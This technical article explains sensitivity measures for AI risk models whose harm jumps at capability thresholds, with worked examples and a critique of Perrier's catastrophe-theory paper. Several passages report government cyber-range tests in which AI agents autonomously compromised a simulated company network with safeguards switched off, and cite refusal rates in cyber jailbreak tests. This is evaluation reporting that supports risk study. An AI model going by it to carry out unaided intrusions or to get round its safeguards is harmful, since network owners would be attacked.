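# Choosing sensitivity measures for risk models with abrupt capability thresholds

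## What is a sensitivity measure, and what does a capability threshold do to a risk model?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the uncertainty in a mathematical model's output divides among its uncertain inputs. Climate scientists and economists use it to find out which of a model's many uncertain inputs deserve attention. A common shortcut is to move one input at a time away from a baseline and watch the output. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges. This takes more computing, but it detects effects that appear only when two inputs change at once. It also detects abrupt changes in the output at a critical value, which small changes to single inputs miss if the baseline is well below that value.

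A risk model is a function from uncertain inputs to an amount of harm, written $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_k)$. For example, $Y$ could be the yearly damage, in millions of pounds, from AI systems breaking into company networks. A crude model multiplies the number of attempts by the share that succeed and the average cost of a break-in. Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the analyst gives each one a probability distribution.

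Monte Carlo sampling shows how that uncertainty affects the model's output. The computer draws a random value for each input, runs the model and records the harm, repeating this perhaps ten thousand times. The recorded harms approximate the output distribution, which analysts plot as a density curve or a cumulative curve. The density curve is high where many results cluster. The cumulative curve, $F(y)$, gives the share of runs with harm at or below $y$, so it rises from 0 to 1. It is steep where the density peaks and nearly flat over ranges of harm that hardly any runs produce.

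A sensitivity measure is a number that summarises how much a model's output distribution changes when one input is fixed. To calculate it, the analyst fixes the input, for example by setting the cost of a break-in at £2 million, and reruns the whole simulation while everything else varies. This produces a conditional output distribution, which describes the uncertainty about harm that would remain if the cost were known. If it matches the original distribution, knowing the cost doesn't help. Because the true value is unknown, the analyst repeats this for many values and summarises the changes, usually by averaging them. Measures differ mainly in how they quantify the change. Sobol indices use variance, Borgonovo's delta and the PAWN index use distances between whole distributions, and mutual information uses entropy.

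An input's score depends on both how uncertain the input is and how strongly it affects the model's output. An input whose value is known exactly scores zero, even if a small change in it would double the harm. A ranking by score is useful for choosing what to measure next, because learning the exact value of the top input would remove the most uncertainty, as the measure defines it. The analyst can also fix low-scoring inputs at typical values, provided the scores include interactions with other inputs. People also use rankings to decide where to intervene, but rankings are less suited to that. If a company knows exactly how fast it patches its software, patching speed scores zero, yet patching faster may still be the best thing the company can do. The number of skilled criminals could rank first even though the company can't change it.

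### Three things called a threshold

Writers on AI risk use the word "threshold" for at least three different things, and each has its own effect on a model.

A capability threshold can make harm jump abruptly. Suppose AI agents cannot finish an intrusion into a well-defended network without human help. The share of attempts that succeed stays near zero however many people try. Once the agents can finish, that share rises sharply to a sizeable level, and the harm function jumps at that level of capability.

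A change of slope is milder than a jump. A security team that can investigate 100 alerts a day misses none when 90 arrive and misses 10 when 110 arrive. Harm starts to rise at 100 alerts but doesn't jump there, so runs just below and just above 100 give almost the same result.

A policy line is a level of measured capability at which a developer or regulator has committed to add safeguards. People choose the level and can change it. Crossing the line may well reduce modelled harm. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model round its own restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through therefore falls from 41% to 8.5%. If a risk model added safeguards of that strength at a policy line, harm from this kind of misuse would rise with capability, drop nearly fivefold at the line,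 and then rise again. The drop would come from the safeguards rather than from an abrupt change in the technology, and it would apply only to models whose developer controls access.

### Two regimes in one distribution

A jump splits a model into two regimes, meaning the model's behaviour on one side of the threshold and its behaviour on the other. The input whose value decides the side is the threshold input. When its value is uncertain, some Monte Carlo runs land in one regime and the rest in the other. Write $p$ for the crossing probability, the chance that the threshold lies behind us already. The cumulative output distribution is then a weighted blend,

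$$F(y) = (1-p)\,F_0(y) + p\,F_1(y),$$

with $F_0$ for harm below the threshold and $F_1$ for harm above it.

Suppose damage below the threshold follows a bell curve with a mean of £10 million and a standard deviation of £2 million, damage above it follows one with a mean of £50 million and a standard deviation of £10 million, and $p$ is 0.3. Average damage is then £22 million, but only about one run in 200 lands within £6 million of that average. The density has two peaks with a near-empty valley between them, so the cumulative curve rises to 0.7, flattens, and then rises again. If the analyst learns the threshold input, one of the peaks disappears, whereas learning the cost of a break-in leaves both peaks in place, though each gets narrower and may shift.

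Blending two regimes does not always give two peaks. Two equally likely bell curves of the same width merge into a single hump unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A second peak can also be too low to see. This happens if the lower regime stays as it was, $p$ is cut to 0.02, and harm above the threshold follows a Pareto distribution starting at £50 million. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding $y$ falls only as a power of $y$, here $(50/y)^{1.5}$. A histogram of the runs then shows one peak at £10 million and a few very large values. The 2% of runs above the threshold supply nearly a quarter of the expected damage. This heavy tail comes from the Pareto distribution, not from the blending. Blending two bell curves can make the output lopsided, but its extremes still die away as fast as a bell curve's.

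These effects occur in the transition region, the range of settings in which the threshold input's uncertainty spans the threshold. Suppose capability is measured on a scale where the threshold is at 0 and the analyst's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1. A central estimate of −3 gives a crossing probability $p$ of about 0.1%, so the model effectively has one regime. The probability is 16% at −1, 50% at 0, and 84% at +1. If the region is defined as $p$ between 1% and 99%, it covers central estimates from −2.3 to +2.3.

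The width of that region comes from the analyst's uncertainty, so it can change even when the AI systems don't. Measuring capability twice as precisely halves the width. If the threshold's position is as uncertain as the capability, the region widens to about ±3.3.

### How abrupt is AI capability?

The case for putting jumps into AI risk models rests partly on how capabilities have arrived. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models beat its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for attack tests, in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. No model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network, until April.

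Zero Energy was a harder target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and endpoint protection. AISI did not plant a way in. The models started on a machine with network access but no domain credentials, and had to recover the password hash of the research domain's chief administrator account. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs; an infrastructure fault cut one more run short. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours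 and cost $429.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above about 78%, but only under the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and kept the test range off the internet. Automated endpoint protection was running, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to what it caught. One Windows defence for stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is rare now. A router misconfiguration also let the models pose as machines already inside the network and reach protected services that should have taken more work to reach. Mathur notes that AISI called this an unintended start from a position of assumed compromise.

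So the network with its intended defences might or might not have stopped them. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, Help Net Security reports. A risk modeller would read that as a crossing probability well away from both 0 and 1. Experts had also just misjudged where the threshold was. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

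A jump from no successes to all successes between two releases may not be a discontinuity in ability, because nobody observes the models that might have existed in between. Counting only complete attacks also exaggerates the jump. If an attack takes 50 independent steps that must all work, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 200, and would most likely show no successes in a dozen runs. At 99% per step it finishes six times in ten, and at 99.9%, 95 times in 100. Reliability per step may therefore have risen smoothly even though the rate of complete attacks jumped.

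Compute budgets can produce the same illusion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* plots capability against the computing power an agent may use on a task. Longer tasks need more of it, so a fixed cap cuts them off first, and a model making slow progress scores zero, just like a model making none. No model that AISI tried could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of skilled human work to about 4 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the gap between releases looks wider when budgets are large.

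Graded tests of the same models support the view that ability rose more smoothly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rises from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved an elite challenge. The difficulty grades are evidently loose, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. These gains are large but partial, whereas the same two models went from never succeeding to always succeeding on Zero Energy. A pass-or-fail test shows a jump only when ability crosses the test's threshold, and misses other changes in ability.

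Progress has also been accelerating. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in the November 2025 estimate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. With growth this fast, capability can cross a fixed threshold between two model releases even if the trend is smooth.

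Some evidence points the other way. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and that AISI saw nothing like this on its earlier ranges. This might be a new kind of ability, but models also had less reason to do original research on the earlier ranges, because AISI had planted routes to compromise in them. We therefore can't tell from this observation whether the ability is new.

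A sensitivity analysis can proceed without settling that question. It depends on how steep the harm function is compared with the spread of the input. In the 50-step example, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as reliability per step rises from 95.5% to 99.8%. If an analyst can only place reliability somewhere between 80% and 99.9%, the function is in effect a jump, because most runs land on one side of the steep stretch or the other. Knowing that reliability lies between 97% and 98% narrows the chance of success to between 22% and 36%, where the slope is gentle and there is effectively no second regime.

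### Perrier's model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, assumes the jump and tries to derive the heavy tail from it. The paper uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump from one stable state to another when a control parameter passes a critical value. The parameter, $\alpha$, might stand for training compute or for the intensity of attacks on a system's safeguards; Perrier leaves that open. Harm, $Y$, is zero when $\alpha$ is below the critical value $\alpha_c$. From $\alpha_c$ upwards it equals $g(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the state the system jumps to, which depends on $\alpha$, and $g$ converts that state into a loss. Since $\alpha$ is random and can fall on either side of $\alpha_c$, the distribution of $Y$ combines a lump of probability at zero with the distribution of losses above the threshold, which Perrier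 intends to be heavy-tailed.

The central theorem is meant to tie the chance of extreme harm to the chance of crossing. For large $y$, Perrier assumes that

$$\Pr(Y > y) = \Pr(\alpha \ge \alpha_c + \eta(y)),$$

with an offset $\eta(y)$ that shrinks to zero as $y$ grows, and concludes that bounding the tail amounts to bounding the crossing probability. The same theorem goes on to say that if the jump scales as a positive power of the distance past the threshold, the offset is $C y^{1/p}$ (the $p$ here is Perrier's exponent and not the crossing probability). That offset grows with $y$. Both statements cannot describe one model, and the proof slides from one to the other by allowing $\tilde{x}$ to follow either a negative or a positive power.

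Let $d = \alpha - \alpha_c$ be the distance past the threshold, and let harm be either $d^k$ or $d^{-k}$, with $k$ positive. The two cases are easier to consider separately.

With $Y = d^k$, harm exceeds $y$ when $d$ exceeds the growing offset $y^{1/k}$. But harm now starts from zero at the threshold, so there is no jump, and with $k = 1$ only the slope changes. The heavy tail doesn't follow either, because harm has a Pareto tail only if $\alpha$ already has one. If $\alpha$ follows a bell curve and $k = 1/2$, the tail of harm is thinner than a bell curve's. Perrier's working example, the fold with potential $x^3 - \alpha x$, belongs to this case. Its stable state is at $\sqrt{\alpha/3}$, which is close to zero just past the threshold. Below the threshold the fold has no stable state, although the set-up requires a safe one there.

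With $Y = d^{-k}$, harm grows without bound near the threshold and declines further out. Harm above $y$ then requires $\alpha$ to lie between $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_c + y^{-1/k}$, so the inequality in the theorem points the wrong way. Read literally, the theorem's first statement implies that the chance of harm above $y$ levels off at the crossing probability however large $y$ becomes, so every crossing would cause infinite harm. With the inequality reversed, the chance of harm above $y$ is roughly the density of $\alpha$ at the threshold times $y^{-1/k}$. This is a Pareto tail, and it requires only that $\alpha$ have some probability just above $\alpha_c$. But the model assumes that a system barely past the threshold does more damage than one far beyond it, which few people would assume about AI.

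Part of the argument holds in both cases, because harm above zero requires crossing the threshold. The crossing probability is therefore an upper bound on the chance of any given level of harm, and Perrier's practical advice to keep such parameters well away from their critical values stands. But the bound can be far higher than the actual chance. If the parameter is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on the threshold, and harm is $Y = d^{-1/2}$, the crossing probability is 50% while the chance of harm above 10 is 0.4%.

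A modeller who wants a true jump with a heavy tail above it can assume both, as in the Pareto example with its £50 million minimum, without deriving one from the other. In the version where harm grows without bound, its variance is infinite whenever $k$ is 1/2 or more. The variance is also infinite in the Pareto example. Sobol indices are shares of the output's variance, so they are undefined in these cases.

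## What do the four measures compute?

Infinite variance is a problem only for the Sobol indices. Delta, the PAWN index and mutual information compare whole distributions, and a distribution exists whether or not its variance is finite. The measures still have a lot in common. Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, writes the first-order Sobol index, delta and mutual information in a single form, up to a constant factor:

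$$\text{score of } X_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\big[\,d(Y,\; Y\mid X_i)\,\big].$$

Here $d$ is a measure of how far the conditional output distribution is from the original one, and $\mathbb{E}_{X_i}$ is the average over $X_i$, weighted by probability. PAWN has the same form when its summary statistic is a mean.

A small example that can be worked out by hand shows how the measures differ. Suppose a break-in causes repair costs, $X_1$, and lost business, $X_2$, both in millions of pounds. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and the total damage is $Y = X_1 + X_2$. The density of $Y$ is a triangle that rises from 0 to a peak at 1 and falls to zero at 2. If the analyst learns that the repair cost is $x$, the damage is equally likely to be anywhere from $x$ to $x + 1$, so the density becomes a flat block. Both inputs get the same score because they play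 identical roles in the model.

### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol showed in the early 1990s how to split a model into a sum of simpler functions:

$$f(X) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots k}(X_1,\dots,X_k).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean output. The function $f_i$ gives the change in the mean when $X_i$ takes a particular value, so $f_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i = x] - f_0$. The function $f_{ij}$ is what remains of the joint effect of two inputs after subtracting $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$. When the inputs are independent these functions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output:

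$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1\dots k}.$$

The first-order Sobol index is the share that belongs to one input alone,

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To calculate $S_i$, the analyst fixes $X_i$, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of $X_i$. The analyst then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of the output. The result is also the expected share of variance that would go away if the analyst learned the value of $X_i$. In the example, average damage is $x + 0.5$ when the repair cost is $x$. The variance of this average is 1/12 and the variance of total damage is 1/6, so $S_1$ is 0.5.

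The total Sobol index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, reverses the procedure. The analyst fixes every input except $X_i$, records how much the output still varies, and averages:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all inputs except } X_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

This includes every term of the decomposition in which $X_i$ appears. The two costs don't interact, so $T_1$ is also 0.5. Inputs do interact when they are multiplied. Let $X_1$ now be the share of attempted break-ins that succeed and $X_2$ the damage, in millions of pounds, if all of them succeeded, again both uniform between 0 and 1, with $Y = X_1 X_2$. The variance is 7/144. Each input contributes 3/144 alone and the interaction contributes 1/144, so $S_i$ is 3/7 and $T_i$ is 4/7 for each input. With ten inputs, the decomposition has 1,023 terms, so analysts usually report only the ten first-order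 and ten total indices.

Both indices run from 0 to 1, but zero means something different for each. A total index of zero means that the input has no effect and the analyst can fix it anywhere. A first-order index of zero means only that the input doesn't move the mean. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2011), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, illustrate this with the Ishigami function, a standard test case:

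$$Y = \sin X_1 + 7\sin^2 X_2 + 0.1\,X_3^4 \sin X_1,$$

with each input uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The effect of $X_3$ comes multiplied by $\sin X_1$, which averages zero, so $S_3$ is exactly zero. Yet fixing $X_3$ plainly changes the distribution of $Y$. The total index does detect this: it works out at 0.24.

### Delta

Emanuele Borgonovo, a decision scientist at Bocconi University, introduced delta in 2007 in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*. The argument for it is that a decision-maker's knowledge about harm consists of the whole distribution, so a measure of what an input contributes to that knowledge should refer to the whole distribution too. The analyst draws the density of harm before and after fixing $X_i$, measures the area between the two curves, averages that area over the values of $X_i$, and halves it:

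$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left[\int \big|f_Y(y) - f_{Y\mid X_i}(y)\big|\,dy\right].$$

The area is 0 if the curves coincide and 2 if they don't overlap at all, so half the area ranges from 0 to 1. This half-area, which statisticians call the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

If the repair cost is $x$, damage must lie between $x$ and $x + 1$. The triangle has $x^2/2$ of its probability below that range and $(1-x)^2/2$ above it. The sum of these is the probability that moves into the range when we learn $x$. It is 0.5 if $x$ is 0 or 1, and 0.25 if $x$ is 0.5. Delta is the average of this sum over $x$, which is 1/3.

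Delta is zero only if the output is statistically independent of the input. For all the inputs together, it equals 1 if harm has a continuous distribution, because knowing every input shrinks the distribution to a point. Delta doesn't depend on how far the probability moves. Once the two densities stop overlapping, half the area between them is 1 whether they are £1 million or £1 billion apart.

### PAWN

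Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener proposed PAWN in 2015. It compares cumulative curves. For each fixed value $x$, the analyst finds the largest vertical gap between them, a quantity known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$K_i(x) = \max_y \big|F_Y(y) - F_{Y\mid X_i = x}(y)\big|.$$

The index is then the mean, median or maximum of $K_i(x)$ over the values of $x$. According to the documentation of the SAFE Toolbox, a software package for sensitivity analysis, its advantage over methods that use densities is that it is easier to compute. Sorting the runs gives a cumulative curve directly, whereas estimating a density requires smoothing.

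In the two-cost example, the gap is the larger of $x^2/2$ and $(1-x)^2/2$, because a single cut-off on the damage axis can only capture the probability missing from one end. The gap has a mean of 7/24 (about 0.29), a median of 0.28 and a maximum of 0.5.

These summaries can differ much more than that. Suppose harm is the sum of two normally distributed inputs, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Normal distributions have no upper limit, so a sufficiently extreme value of either input would push harm beyond almost all of its original distribution. The maximum is therefore 1 for both inputs, although the second barely affects harm. In practice, the maximum an analyst finds depends on how extreme a value they try. The median has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't change when the largest gaps grow. An input that has a very large effect in a tenth of its range and a slight effect elsewhere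 will have a low median. A mean or maximum of zero implies that the output is independent of the input, but a median of zero implies only that at least half the input's values leave the output distribution unchanged.

PAWN also lets the analyst restrict the search for the largest gap to a range of outputs, such as extreme losses. Scores for extreme outputs are necessarily small, so they are useful only for comparing inputs with each other. For example, if 1% of runs exceed the chosen level of harm, no input's mean score over that range can be more than 0.02.

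### Why mean PAWN cannot exceed delta

Mean PAWN and delta both lie between 0 and 1, and mean PAWN is never larger than delta. Fix an input at $x$, and let $A$ be the set of outputs where the original density is higher than the conditional one. Each density encloses an area of 1, so the original curve's excess on $A$ equals the conditional curve's excess everywhere else. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that half the area between the curves is therefore the amount by which fixing the input lowers the probability of $A$. No other set has a larger difference, because leaving out part of $A$ or adding outputs from outside it cannot increase the difference.

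PAWN's gap is also a difference in probability, but only for sets of the form "harm at or below $y$". It therefore cannot be larger:

$$\max_y \big|F_Y(y) - F_{Y\mid X_i = x}(y)\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\int \big|f_Y(y) - f_{Y\mid X_i = x}(y)\big|\,dy.$$

Averaging both sides over the input's distribution gives mean PAWN ≤ $\delta_i$. In the example that is 0.29 against 0.33.

The inequality is guaranteed only if both sides are averaged over the same distribution. If the analyst calculated PAWN only for repair costs of 0 and £1 million, its mean would be 0.5, well above delta. The inequality also doesn't apply to PAWN's maximum, which is 0.5 here.

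How closely delta and PAWN agree depends on how learning the input changes the distribution. If it moves probability in one direction, from low harm to high or the reverse, a single cut-off captures the whole difference and PAWN's gap equals half the area. If it narrows a symmetric distribution around its centre, probability leaves both ends and PAWN's gap is half that size. For example, an input that shifts harm in one direction by a total variation distance of 0.2 scores 0.2 on both measures. An input that narrows or widens a symmetric distribution by a distance of 0.3 scores 0.3 on delta but 0.15 on PAWN, so the two measures rank these inputs in opposite orders.

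In 2013, Baucells and Borgonovo proposed a measure that fixes this by adding the largest gap above the original curve to the largest gap below it. This sum is called the Kuiper distance. In the two-cost example, its average is 1/3, the same as delta.

### Mutual information

Claude Shannon introduced mutual information in 1948 in his theory of communication. It starts from entropy, $H(Y) = -\int f_Y(y) \ln f_Y(y)\,dy$, which is larger the more widely the probability spreads. The analyst calculates the entropy of harm, then the entropy that remains when $X_i$ is fixed at each of its values, and takes the average fall:

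$$I(X_i; Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\big[H(Y \mid X_i = x)\big].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives 0.69 nats of information. For the two costs, measured in millions of pounds, the triangle has an entropy of 0.5 nats and the flat block 0, so the mutual information is 0.5 nats.

The same number comes out of Da Veiga's form if $d$ is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the conditional distribution from the original:

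$$I(X_i; Y) = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left[\int f_{Y\mid X_i}(y)\,\ln\frac{f_{Y\mid X_i}(y)}{f_Y(y)}\,dy\right].$$

Learning that the repair cost is zero gives 1 nat, learning that it is £0.5 million gives 0.31 nats, and the average over all possible repair costs is again 0.5 nats.

The order of the two densities matters. An earlier measure by Park and Ahn used the original density where this formula has the conditional one. Borgonovo and colleagues object that Park and Ahn's measure divides by zero whenever fixing an input makes some outputs impossible, which happens for every value of the repair cost in the two-cost example. The objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to mutual information, because any output that is possible after fixing the input was possible before.

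Mutual information is zero only when the input and output are independent, and it has no upper limit: it is infinite if one input completely determines a continuous output. When the output is a sum of independent, normally distributed inputs, mutual information equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - S_i)$, where $S_i$ is the first-order index. An index of 0.5 then corresponds to 0.35 nats, and an index of 0.9 corresponds to 1.15 nats.

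Some analysts divide this measure by $H(Y)$ to get a ratio that looks like a share. Da Veiga credits the ratio to Krzykacz-Hausmann. It is risky for continuous outputs because their entropy depends on the units. In the example, the ratio is 1 when damage is in millions of pounds and 0.07 when it is in thousands.

### Putting harm on a logarithmic scale

Harm from AI could range over many orders of magnitude, and analysts often plot and model such quantities as logarithms. Taking the logarithm keeps the runs in the same order. It doesn't change the probability of any set of outcomes or the height of the cumulative curve at each run, so delta and PAWN stay the same. Mutual information also stays the same, because the stretching of the axis cancels in the ratio of densities. Borgonovo and colleagues prove this for delta under any increasing transformation, and Da Veiga notes it for a family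 of measures that includes mutual information. Sobol indices stay the same only under linear changes, such as converting pounds to dollars.

The two small models show the difference. These are the scores of either input:

| Measure | Sum of two costs | Share × damage | Logarithm of share × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
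| Delta | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean PAWN | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the interaction disappears from the Sobol indices.

Measuring harm on a logarithmic scale instead of in pounds can also reverse a Sobol ranking. In this example, the share of successful attempts is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the damage if every attempt succeeded follows a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a variance of 0.5. In pounds, the first-order index is 0.54 for the damage and 0.28 for the share. On the logarithmic scale, it is 0.33 for the damage and 0.67 for the share. Differences between very low shares barely change harm in pounds, which is close to zero anyway, but they change its logarithm a lot. Both rankings are correct, because one concerns the variance of harm and the other the variance of its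 logarithm. Mutual information ranks the damage slightly higher on both scales, by 0.07 nats.

Borgonovo and colleagues use a product of five identical lognormal inputs to argue for delta. Each input has a delta of 0.16 but a first-order index of about 0.01, which suggests that learning its value is almost useless. In a sum of five normal inputs, each has the same delta but a first-order index of 0.2. The example is a fair argument against relying on the first-order index, but a weaker one against Sobol indices in general. The total index of each lognormal input works out to 0.64, so anyone who reported both indices would see that the inputs matter through their interactions.

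In some models, such as Perrier's, harm can be exactly zero, where the logarithm is undefined. An analyst can use $\ln(1 + Y)$ instead. This does not change delta, PAWN or mutual information, but it makes the Sobol indices depend on whether harm is measured in pounds or millions of pounds.

### Infinite variance

If harm has a Pareto tail, its variance is finite only when the exponent is above 2. At 2 or below, Sobol indices are undefined, but software will still print values for them because any finite set of runs has a finite variance.

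Real harm has some upper limit, so an analyst might cap it to make the variance finite, but the result then depends largely on the cap. With the £50 million minimum and exponent of 1.5 from the earlier example, and a cap already far above the minimum, raising the cap a hundredfold multiplies the variance about tenfold and gives more importance to any input that affects the far tail. Taking logarithms also makes the variance of a Pareto variable finite, but the indices then describe orders of magnitude. Delta and PAWN need neither a cap nor logarithms, because they can't exceed 1 whatever the shape of the tail.

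### Do the scores add up?

For independent inputs, the first-order Sobol indices and the interaction shares of the variance add up to exactly 1. In the product model, each input's first-order index is 3/7 and the interaction share is 1/7. Shapley effects, which are also variance-based, give one number per input. They use a rule from cooperative game theory to divide the interactions among the inputs involved, and they also add up to 1. Each input in the product model then gets 1/2.

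The other three measures have no counterpart to this. Delta is 1/3 for each of the two costs and 1 for both together, so 1/3 seems to be missing even though the costs don't interact. Mutual information does add up in sequence, since the information from $X_1$ plus the additional information from $X_2$ once $X_1$ is known equals the information from both together. But each input's share generally depends on which one the analyst learns first, and the total is infinite for a continuous output.

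Distribution-based methods can still detect some interactions. Baroni and Francke (2020) suggested shifting every conditional distribution so that its mean is zero, then comparing the shifted distributions using delta. If an input only adds to the output, the shifted distributions all coincide and delta is zero. Learning the repair cost always leaves a block £1 million wide, but learning the share of successful attempts leaves a block whose width is that share, which reveals an interaction. Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues prove that a positive result is always evidence of interaction in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026).

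They also show that an input can affect the output even when its delta, PAWN, mutual information and first-order Sobol index are all zero. Their counterexample is $Y = (X_1 + X_2) \bmod 1$. Suppose $X_1$ is the time of day an attack starts and $X_2$ is how long it lasts, both measured in days and uniformly random between 0 and 1. $Y$ is then the time of day the attack ends. Knowing only the start or only the duration leaves every end time equally likely, so these measures are zero for both inputs. But the two inputs together determine the end time exactly, and the total Sobol index is 1 for both. An analyst who wants to hold unimportant inputs constant should therefore check the total index first, whatever measure they use for the ranking.

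All this assumes independent inputs. In a model of AI misuse, the inputs may well be correlated, since more capable tools probably attract more attackers. The variance decomposition is then no longer unique. Suppose two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and the model's output is $X_1$. The first-order indices are 1 for $X_1$ and 0.64 for $X_2$, which add up to 1.64, and the total index of $X_1$ falls to 0.36. Delta, PAWN and mutual information keep their definitions and ranges, but they too give $X_2$ a positive score (0.51 nats for mutual information), although the model never uses it. These scores are correct as measures of information, because $X_2$ provides a lot of information about $X_1$, but they don't imply that changing $X_2$ would change the harm.

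### When learning an input raises the variance

Borgonovo and colleagues cite a 2006 example of Borgonovo's as evidence against treating variance as a measure of uncertainty. The model is $Y = e^{X_1}|\sin X_2|$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. The variance of $Y$ is 2.72. The first-order index of $X_2$ is about 0.09, so a decision-maker should expect learning $X_2$ to reduce the variance by about 9%. But if they learn that $X_2$ is 1, the variance rises to 3.31. Someone who equates variance with uncertainty would have to say that learning the exact value of an input made them less certain, and might refuse the information even if it were nearly free.

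In this model, nearly half of the probability of $X_2$ lies on values that raise the variance, so the chosen value is not a rare exception. The first-order index remains correct because it averages over all the values, and on average the variance can never rise.

Entropy can behave in the same way. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents can break into a hardened network, and then sees a test result that raises it to 50%. The variance of that yes-or-no question rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and its entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. The analyst has learned something important but is now less sure of the answer. Delta avoids this problem because it measures only how much the distribution moved, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a result that makes the analyst more certain from one that makes the analyst less certain.

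According to Borgonovo, variance is enough to describe a decision-maker's uncertainty if the output follows a bell curve or if the decision-maker's utility is a quadratic function of the output. Neither condition is likely to hold when harm jumps at a threshold.

The argument for variance is that its indices have a direct practical meaning. Lo Piano and colleagues show that if the analyst fixes an input at a randomly chosen value, the mean squared error in the model's output is $2\,T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, where $T_i$ is the input's total index. In the model that multiplies share and damage, this gives a typical error of £0.24 million. Delta can't be converted into pounds in a comparable way. This practical meaning and the decomposition are good reasons to keep Sobol indices for simplifying a model and finding its interactions, but they don't answer Borgonovo's objection, which is about describing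 what a decision-maker knows.

### Newer measures

Much recent work tries to combine the advantages of both kinds of measure. Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis via Optimal Transport*, build an index from the cheapest way of rearranging one distribution into another, as if probability were a pile of earth. Unlike delta, the result depends on how far the probability has to travel. With a single output and a cost equal to the squared distance, the index is

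$$\iota_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{X_i}\big[\text{cheapest cost of turning } Y \text{ into } Y \mid X_i\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The index is 0 only if the input and output are independent, and 1 only if the input determines the output. It is the sum of three parts, which measure the change in the mean, the change in spread and any other change in shape (Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025, in the paper on *gsaot*, a software package for these indices). The part for the mean is exactly half the first-order Sobol index. In the two-cost example the index is 0.30, with 0.25 from the mean, 0.04 from the spread and 0.01 from the shape.

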